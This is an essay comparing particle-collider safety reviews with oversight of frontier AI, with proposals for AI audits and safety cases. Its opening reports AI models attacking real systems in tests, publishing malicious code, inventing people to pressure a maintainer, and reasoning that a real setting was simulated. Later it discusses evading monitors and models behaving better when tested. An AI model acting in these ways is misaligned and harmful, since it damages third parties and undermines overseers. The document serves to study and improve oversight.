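| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
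| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Eventually concluded that the system was real and stopped |

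In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that it mainly blamed the models' surroundings. It was cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped by itself.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

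Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also became less optimistic about the research model that had stopped. When researchers reran that incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The incident during one of AISI's own hacking tests in July makes it harder to blame the model's surroundings. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for that test. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed.

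AISI later found that the model would continue even when told that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Conditions were similar for all four models, so most of the difference must come from the models themselves.

Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. During a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. Its human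 reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such flaws as false alarms. But Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause.

Anthropic may still have been right to rate the risk of catastrophe from its models as low. In all four incidents, the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempts to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. But the company admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this serious, and its ratings rely partly on those checks.

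The January incident also makes a model's clean record less reassuring. METR had taken some reassurance from Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use, but an early version of that model had already broken into real systems, and nobody discovered the break-in for about seven months. It happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use, but it does show that a record may look clean only because nobody has looked closely enough. In a follow-up letter written when Anthropic had disclosed only the later incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught those incidents.

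Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment. It now uses a program that blocks attempted escapes as they happen, and asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed. Testers should also make sure that each task has a solution, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.

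Anthropic says the live blocking program reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. OpenAI's new safeguards could have the same weakness, since they depend heavily on monitoring what models write as they reason.

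Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This gives METR more freedom to find what Anthropic missed than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

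## Which features made CERN's conclusion credible?

The LHC's clean record is poor evidence that CERN reviewed it well, so trust in the conclusion must depend on how the physicists reached it. Comparing three reviews makes it easier to tell which parts of the process deserve the credit than studying one, because the three dealt with much the same dangers but had different kinds of authors, checks and evidence. CERN produced two, the LSSG report of 2003 and the LSAG report of 2008. Brookhaven National Laboratory commissioned the other in 1999 for RHIC, its own heavy-ion collider.

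### Brookhaven's review of RHIC

In the summer of 1999, as Brookhaven was getting RHIC ready, the *Sunday Times* and a letter in *Scientific American* raised the fear that it could cause a disaster. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to gather the arguments about each danger in one report. Busza and Jaffe worked at MIT, Sandweiss at Yale and Wilczek at the Institute for Advanced Study. None listed Brookhaven as an employer, but all four had research money from the US Department of Energy, which also paid for RHIC.

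They finished *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) that October and saw no reason to delay the machine. They gave most of their attention to strangelets. For a strangelet from RHIC to destroy the Earth, four things would all have to be true:

1. Strange matter in bulk is stable without outside pressure.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm.
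3. RHIC's collisions can make such a lump.
4. The lump has a negative charge, so it attracts atomic nuclei. A positive one would repel them.

Experts thought each of these unlikely, and the four physicists considered theory alone enough to exclude a disaster. They still wanted evidence from nature, and found it on the Moon. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years:

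10²⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁶

If RHIC could be expected to make one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should already have made tens of millions of billions of them on the Moon, but the Moon has not been destroyed.

Three physicists with ties to CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, wrote a parallel paper and pointed out a weakness in this comparison. It was the problem of speed that CERN later faced with black holes: a strangelet made on the Moon would probably break up in the lunar soil, while one from RHIC could be almost at rest. The three therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some strangelets would be slow. New stars would sweep these up as they formed and then explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. From the observed number of supernovae, the three calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet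 was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. Over RHIC's planned ten years, that gives

10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸

which is the one-in-50-million limit that Adrian Kent later criticised.

### What the Brookhaven authors had to withdraw

The Brookhaven paper used a result from a draft of the parallel paper but misinterpreted it. It described the limit of 10⁻¹⁹ as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision, at which RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average. It would then have about a 63% chance of making at least one, so the comparison was not useful for judging safety.

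Another problem involved short-lived strangelets. If a strangelet decayed after a second, no star could sweep it up in time, so astronomers could learn nothing about it by counting supernovae. At RHIC, though, a second would be plenty of time for it to come to rest and start growing. The paper thanks Kent for correspondence about this, along with Walter Wagner, who later sued to stop the LHC.

In May 2000, the four physicists issued a substantially revised version. They removed the reassuring descriptions of their limits and conceded that, under the harshest assumptions, no limit based only on observation was fully satisfactory. In their most demanding lunar case, with heavy nuclei at RHIC's full energy, the upper limit on the probability of a dangerous strangelet was 1, which rules nothing out. They now based their safety case on theory and still found it compelling.

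That position is defensible, but it was not the one that had reassured everybody. In an online version of his paper, Calogero (2001) recounts that *Nature* rejected the parallel paper as not interesting enough for its readers, then ran a commentary in which two distinguished physicists repeated the argument about the Moon without mentioning the objection to it. *Physics Letters B* accepted the parallel paper one day after submission, so peer review can't have added much. As far as Kent knew, nobody asked the government to reconsider its authorisation after the revision. In October 2002, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

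### The flaw that nobody noticed for years

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone pointed out a more basic gap. It credits the discovery to *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005).

Physicists had argued that if high-energy collisions could cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have caused it long ago, and we are still here. But nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed, so we would have the same evidence of survival whether the universe was perfectly safe or most planets had perished and ours had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that our survival doesn't even rule out a universe in which a typical region gets sterilised every 10,000 years.

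How much this weakens the argument depends on the disaster. We would have survived the destruction of a distant star, so the argument from supernovae is mostly unaffected. The planets also still pull on each other normally after 4.6 billion years, so none of them has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. A vacuum bubble is different because it would expand at the speed of light, so the sky would look intact to everyone until the moment they died.

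This gap was awkward because Busza and colleagues had written that theory alone could hardly give a compelling limit for vacuum decay, and had turned to cosmic rays for that reason. Ord and colleagues say that RHIC ran on the basis of a flawed safety report, which seems too harsh about strangelets but fair about vacuum decay.

Tegmark and Bostrom also proposed a repair. If catastrophes often wiped out whole regions of space, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years, with 99.9% confidence. They also took from the Brookhaven report that nature would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators:

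10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² a year

Kent then found mistakes in the repaired argument. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he objects that most of the proposed catastrophes could destroy a planet only after it had formed, so its formation date can't show how often they happen. Vacuum decay may be an exception, since it could stop planets from forming. He also notes that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

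The LSAG's argument about vacuum bubbles has the same gap, because it also starts from the survival of the visible Universe. Its argument about black holes avoids this gap, because if black holes were destroying white dwarfs, we would still be alive to notice that old white dwarfs were missing.

### Weighing the features

| | Brookhaven, 1999 | LSSG, 2003 | LSAG, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on the laboratory's staff | None of 4 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
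| Reviewers answering to a governing body | None known | None known | The SPC |
| Most disputed argument | The Moon and stars have survived | Black holes evaporate | White dwarfs have survived |
| Time from publication to first collisions | About 8 months | About 6 years | Over a year |

Using outside authors made surprisingly little difference. Brookhaven's authors were all outsiders, and they had to withdraw more than either of CERN's groups did. The problem with the Moon argument was pointed out by physicists linked to CERN, which was also planning heavy-ion collisions. An author from another field may be more useful than one from another laboratory. Tegmark worked at MIT, like Busza and Jaffe, but his co-author Bostrom was a philosopher who had written a book about how the conditions needed for observers to exist bias what they observe.

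Only the LSAG report went to reviewers who answered to a governing body. The Scientific Policy Committee did no new calculations and strengthened some of the wording, so it probably added little to the physics. Brookhaven would still have benefited from such a committee. Marburger wanted RHIC to run and had commissioned the report himself, and a reviewer working for someone above him might have questioned the "comfortable margin of error" before officials relied on it. Brookhaven would also have had an obvious place to send the revised version.

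Both laboratories published their reports in full, which is how the mistakes came to light. Kent, Wagner, Tegmark and Bostrom had no official role in the reviews and could object only because they could read the reasoning. But because both laboratories published, publication can't explain why one argument was better than another.

The evidence seems to have mattered most. All three groups could use natural collisions, which no physicist could tamper with, but these matched the collisions in the machine more closely in some cases than in others. At Brookhaven, the limits from observation disappeared under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions. Giddings and Mangano made pessimistic assumptions throughout and still got an answer from white dwarfs.

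Ord and colleagues praise the way that the black-hole paper stacks its three arguments, about evaporation, electric charge and dense stars, so that each covers the case in which the previous one fails. The supernova calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps, and a mistake in any of them could spoil the result. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about

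30 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.003

or 0.3%, which is vastly more than one in 50 million.

Using several arguments together helps only if they can fail separately, and an unknown mistake about gravity might affect all three. An eminent colleague of Calogero's wanted to multiply the small probabilities of disaster from theory by the small probability from observation. Calogero answered with the example of a box containing one black ball and one white ball. Theory gives a chance of one half of drawing the black ball, and a long series of draws also gives one half, but it would be wrong to multiply the two and conclude that the chance is a quarter.

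Ord and his co-authors did not think that the 2008 documents settled the matter. As an illustration, they supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%:

1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ÷ 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0015

They thought such a low figure needed its own argument, from a group that included people outside theoretical physics. This request is reasonable, although the fact that a disaster would require strange physics already partly meets it.

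Brookhaven's authors answered critics better than CERN's in one respect, because they changed their text and thanked the critics who had prompted the changes. Authors' replies are more convincing when they have shown that they will concede a point when a critic is right. CERN's physicists replied to Plaga within weeks but did not address one of his arguments. According to *The Black Hole Case*, they never formally answered Rössler's papers, though other physicists did.

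All three groups met the minimum requirement of finishing before the machines started, but the time left for criticism varied. Kent found mistakes in the Brookhaven report within months, but it took six years for anyone to point out the problem with using survival as evidence. Critics of the LSAG report had more than a year before the first collisions only because the machine broke down. The delay also gave Casadio and his colleagues time to answer Plaga.

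### Independent authors or checkable evidence?

Checkable evidence seems to have done more for the credibility of CERN's case than the independence of its reviewers. This is an inference from the two LHC reports, and neither CERN nor its critics have argued it. CERN called the 2003 panel "a group of independent scientists", which was fair, since five of its six members came from elsewhere. The 2008 group was mostly in-house, yet its argument was stronger because it no longer depended on black holes evaporating. Two physicists, Dimopoulos and Landsberg, had proposed in 2001 that accelerators could test whether black holes evaporate, and it is awkward to rest a safety case on a theory that the machine might be used to test. An astronomer can check the 2008 report's white-dwarf argument against published surveys of stars.

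Two reports are a tiny sample, and the later group had the large advantage of five more years of theory, RHIC's measurements and a 97-page paper. The 2003 panel might have done just as well with the same material. The comparison shows that a mostly in-house group can produce a strong argument, but it doesn't show that independence is useless. Most readers, unlike astrophysicists, can't check the astronomical evidence themselves, so it is reasonable for them to ask who wrote the report and whether anyone without a stake has tried to find flaws in it.

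There is also a good case that outsiders forced the improvement. *The Black Hole Case* attributes the creation of the LSAG to inquiries from journalists and the public, and says that the physicist William Unruh's doubts about evaporation had weakened the 2003 argument. Without that pressure, CERN might have relied on the older report when it started the LHC. The link is even clearer at Brookhaven, where Kent's criticisms led directly to the withdrawal of the worst claims. On this view independence was essential, and the critics provided it rather than the people who wrote the reports.

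This objection is largely right, and it fits the point about evidence, because Kent could correct the Brookhaven report only by reading its numbers. But while the critics found the gaps, Giddings and a CERN physicist filled the largest one with an argument based on white dwarfs. Critics also could not make anyone act on what they found. Kent had shown that the published case for RHIC was wrong in important places, and the machine started that summer without a new authorisation. At CERN, the Council's President could order a second opinion before the LHC started, and the Scientific Policy Committee had to provide one.

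## Which of those features could AI developers adopt?

The board of an AI company could order a second opinion, as the President of CERN's Council did, without waiting for a new law. It could also pay a team to argue that a model is dangerous. Developers can't copy CERN's best evidence. They would find it harder to publish their whole argument, or to finish a review before anyone uses the model, so they would have to adapt both features.

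### A review ordered from above the management

OpenAI's board can already reverse the chief executive's decision on a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an outside review of a risk report. AI developers could therefore adopt this feature almost unchanged, but neither company has a rule requiring such a review before each important release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which the internal advisory group "may" review safety decisions and the board's safety committee may oversee them. CERN's review also depended on one person asking for it, but the Council had only one new machine to consider. A board that faces a new model every few weeks needs a fixed trigger, such as a model reaching the company's highest capability threshold. Otherwise it will probably order reviews only when somebody is already worried.

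A board also has an interest in the answer, because it oversees a business that earns money from the release. A regulator doesn't have that interest, and a company can't replace a regulator that gives an unwelcome answer. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts to examine a model. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. But governments have interests of their own. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June with an order it has never published. If a regulator keeps its reasons secret, the public learns no more than it would from a company.

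The third possibility is a body set up by the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building anything more powerful. OpenAI says its own pause in September was costly, and that it didn't know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. If all developers had to stop at the same point, careful ones wouldn't fall behind by stopping, which would help answer the argument that pausing is pointless because competitors will carry on.

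However, OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It wants to set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that one company's perplexity scores are hard to compare with another's and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If only the developer could measure whether a model was within the limit, it would still be certifying its own models.

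An industry body would also be judging its own members. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead suggests a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation for bad work. Overseeing auditors seems a better job for a shared body than judging models. Company boards could start commissioning reviews now, and a regulator could take over choosing the reviewers once it has enough qualified staff.

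### Two versions of one report

CERN could publish everything because the LSAG report doesn't enable anyone to make a black hole. A complete report on a model's hacking or biological abilities might contain working attacks or a list of gaps in the safeguards. AI developers could therefore adopt this feature only with changes, and the obvious one is to write two versions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy.

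The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out how close the company was to one of its thresholds, and METR noticed only because it had also seen the private version. To remedy this, reviewers who have read the private version could write the public conclusion themselves, or sign a statement that the public version would lead a sensible reader to the same view. Either would take fairly little work, and readers would also benefit from knowing if the reviewers couldn't sign.

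Much of the information that made CERN's process easy to trust wasn't sensitive, such as who sat on the panel from the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) and why its members accepted each argument. A developer could publish its reviewers' names, their main objections and how each board member voted without helping anyone build a weapon.

Publishing two versions would still lose some of the benefit of full publication. Kent, Plaga and Bostrom were not on any list of approved reviewers, and a laboratory would have had little reason to give a philosopher clearance to read about strangelets. A developer could include people from unrelated fields on its cleared panel, but it would still leave out critics it didn't know about.

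### People paid to argue for danger

CERN never appointed the "red team" that Calogero wanted. AI developers are ahead here, because they routinely pay people to attack their safeguards and now also use AI models to do it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the sealed environments in which it trains them, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

But breaking a safeguard is a narrower job than the one Calogero had in mind. A team might spend a month attacking a classifier without asking whether the company should release the model. OpenAI came closer to his idea in the training guidelines it published in September. According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once a training team has finished its safety case, a colleague writes a "dissent report" challenging it and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team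 then has to respond, whereas Plaga had no right to a response at CERN.

Whoever writes a dissent report still works for the people whose plan it criticises. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules for working with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

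Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But whatever the company intended, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably write a milder dissent. Outside dissenters on fixed contracts would have less to fear, especially if the board hired them and published their report with the company's reply. With that addition, AI developers could adopt this feature otherwise unchanged. It would probably work better in AI than in physics, because a dissenter with access to the model can test an objection instead of only arguing for it.

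### Finishing before the start

The SPC finished its review before the LHC's single start. An AI model has at least three comparable points, when the developer starts training it, lets its own staff use it, and releases it to customers. A review that finishes just before release is too late to affect what happened during training or staff use.

Moving the whole review to the beginning wouldn't work either, because some of the evidence wouldn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, improved the monitoring and restored limited access. A panel that read the test results before staff used the model would have seen no sign of these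 failures.

So this feature needs to become a series of smaller reviews, each finished before the next stage begins. Under OpenAI's November process, for example, a model needs a safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to use by employees, and another before customers get it. During training, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies more on keeping the model off the internet and watching it closely.

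OpenAI's written commitments fit this plan less well. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European rules, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An outsider would have to combine several documents to work out which rules apply on the day employees first get a new model.

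Frequent releases are the other obstacle. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model, the software around it and the filters. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. CERN's panel set a similar limit on the white-dwarf argument.

These reviews would take time, but developers have shown they can accept delays when they choose to. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any safety incident.

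### Proposals for outside review

CERN's best evidence was the cosmic-ray record, and a new AI model has no equivalent. Reviewers have to test the model and read the developer's files, so they depend on the developer for access in a way that the SPC did not depend on CERN. The main proposals for outside review are largely meant to address this dependence.

The older proposal is the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In their version, the developer writes the argument that the system is safe, an independent third party usually reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make the decision. CERN divided the work in much the same way in 2008. Under the proposal, an AI developer has to start by assuming the system is unsafe and give convincing reasons to think otherwise.

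Buhl and her colleagues also sketched a safety case in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or higher. The figure was only an illustration, but Kent wanted physicists to choose this kind of limit before they calculated anything. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm and promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

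Nobody yet knows how to show that a model meets a limit of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues admitted that methods were at an early stage, that reliable assurance for much more dangerous systems didn't exist, and that developers and regulators still had to build enough capacity to review the arguments. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases give a false sense of security. There is little hard evidence on whether safety cases work, though most people who use them think they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety assurance researchers at the University of York, found significant limitations in the safety cases that AI researchers have produced so far.

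OpenAI has adopted part of the idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. A month earlier, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run under requirements it had just written for itself, so even an imperfect document that others can read would be an improvement.

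Under the guidelines, several senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. This rule is stricter than CERN's, since the SPC could reach its conclusions by a simple majority. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The board's safety committee can reportedly see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. Doubts from the committee or an auditor would not automatically stop a run, so the proposal addresses the obstacle of timing better than that of independence.

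In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies. Brundage and his co-authors published their auditing plan the same month. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a careful test of one model can miss a badly protected server or a more dangerous model that only employees use. They describe four levels of audit. At each higher level, auditors get more access and take less on trust.

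| Level | Time | What auditors can use | What they could establish | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents | One system has no glaring problems | Already possible |
| 2 | At least several months | Unredacted safety cases, test logs, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as it described | Early to mid-2026 |
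| 3 | Several years | The inside of every model, training data, decisions as they happen | Subtler errors, and some attempts to mislead | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | The company is not seriously deceiving them | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as the next goal for the leading ones. METR's team inside Anthropic already seems to have much of the access that level 2 requires. That access falls short of level 3, if only because the team can't see the models' architecture.

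Audits at the lower levels are much better at catching honest mistakes than lies. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI company might prepare a special version of its model for auditors, and the model itself might also detect that it is being tested. At level 2, auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that customers get the same model the auditors tested. This would catch a substituted model but not one that behaves better when it detects a test, so auditors would also have to look inside the model for signs of such behaviour.

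The SPC would have ranked near the bottom of this scale, since its panel ran no tests. That level of access was enough to review evidence from outside CERN, but AI auditors need much more to reach the same confidence.

Some of the plan's many contributors have a conflict of interest, because they come from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the plan. They are also among the few people who know how such a review goes in practice, much as particle physicists were among the few with the expertise to review the LHC. The plan includes reasonable protections against this kind of conflict, such as making auditors disclose financial ties, stopping companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

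### Is the comparison fair?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement over how much AI developers can borrow from older high-risk fields. Some standards bodies treat the controls used in other dangerous industries as needing only minor adjustments for AI. Rismani and colleagues found that methods for spotting hazards in aviation and medical devices also find problems in machine-learning systems, but that developers have to keep monitoring those systems after release. Other researchers would choose a different tool for each kind of harm, and Kierans and colleagues agree with them.

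Critics say the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails because governments control the weapons centrally, physics limits what the weapons can do, and the disasters they cause are distinct events. Kierans and colleagues accept this objection and use civil nuclear power as their model instead. The objection is also a serious problem for comparing AI with the LHC, because CERN alone controlled the machine, its design set a maximum energy, and everyone knew roughly when it would start. This should discourage anyone who hoped that AI developers could produce their own version of the cosmic-ray argument.

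The LHC does have an advantage over nuclear power and aviation as a model. Engineers in those industries can learn from past accidents, while CERN's reviewers had to judge a disaster that had never happened. Anyone assessing whether an AI system could cause a global catastrophe is in the same position. The objection also has little force against borrowing CERN's division of roles, because the question of whether people who want to go ahead should choose their own reviewers is much the same for a collider and a chatbot.

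Copying the roles wouldn't be enough if nobody wanted to hear bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where people followed formal safety procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". This can happen at AI companies too. OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

### One release under a CERN-style review

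Suppose a developer has just trained a model that can write working attacks on well-protected software, and wants to sell access to it. Before training ended, a board committee chose the reviewers and set a pass mark under which at most one in 1,000 serious attempts to get forbidden help with an attack could succeed. This example uses powers that company boards already have. The review could then run as follows.

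| Weeks | Who acts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Safety staff, with two of the reviewers | A short safety case for use by employees |
| 3–4 | Safety staff | The full safety case for release |
| 5–10 | Reviewers and a paid danger team | New tests, written questions, a dissent report |
| 11 | Safety staff | A written reply and any repairs |
| 12 | Reviewers | A full report for the board and a public version |
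| 13–14 | Outside readers, then the board committee | Criticism, followed by a vote with names attached |

In week 4, the staff report that they made 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards and that all of them failed. If the true success rate were one in 1,000, a run of failures that long would be unlikely:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This is good evidence that the model meets the pass mark, but only against the kinds of trick the staff tried. In week 8, the danger team invents a new kind of trick and gets through in six of 300 attempts, or 2%, which is 20 times the pass mark. The staff retrain the classifier, and the reviewers run thousands more attempts, including variations on the new trick. None succeeds, but the reviewers warn in their report that the danger team needed only a few weeks to find the first weakness. The committee votes to release the model to a small group of security companies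 and to look again in three months.

The committee knew what would count as failure before it saw any results. It still had to use judgment, because someone might find a better attack no matter how many had failed.

The review would need far more people than CERN's did. METR used about two and a half full-time staff for roughly 11 weeks to study the speed of research at Anthropic, which was a single question. Anthropic's risk reports cover four kinds of danger. If each took as much work and the reviewers had six weeks, the company would need about

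4 × 2.5 × 11 ÷ 6 ≈ 18 reviewers

compared with the SPC's panel of five. That is probably too high for later reviews, since much of the work would be learning how the company operates. But few people have the necessary skills, and several developers would be competing for them.

Fourteen weeks is also a long time at the current pace of model releases. A review that began when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June would have ended in mid-September, after the release of Mythos 5.1 and a week before that of Claude Opus 5.5.

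Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a way to avoid repeating the whole process. The safety case allows in advance for some improvement, for example from extra training that uses up to 10% of the original computing power, and the developer must write a new one if the model exceeds that limit. For a small update, the reviewers might need only two weeks to confirm that it is within the limit and rerun the most important tests. However, they could start judging each model by its similarity to the last, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, and carry an old mistake forward. A full review at least once a year, by people who had not worked on the previous one, would make that less likely.
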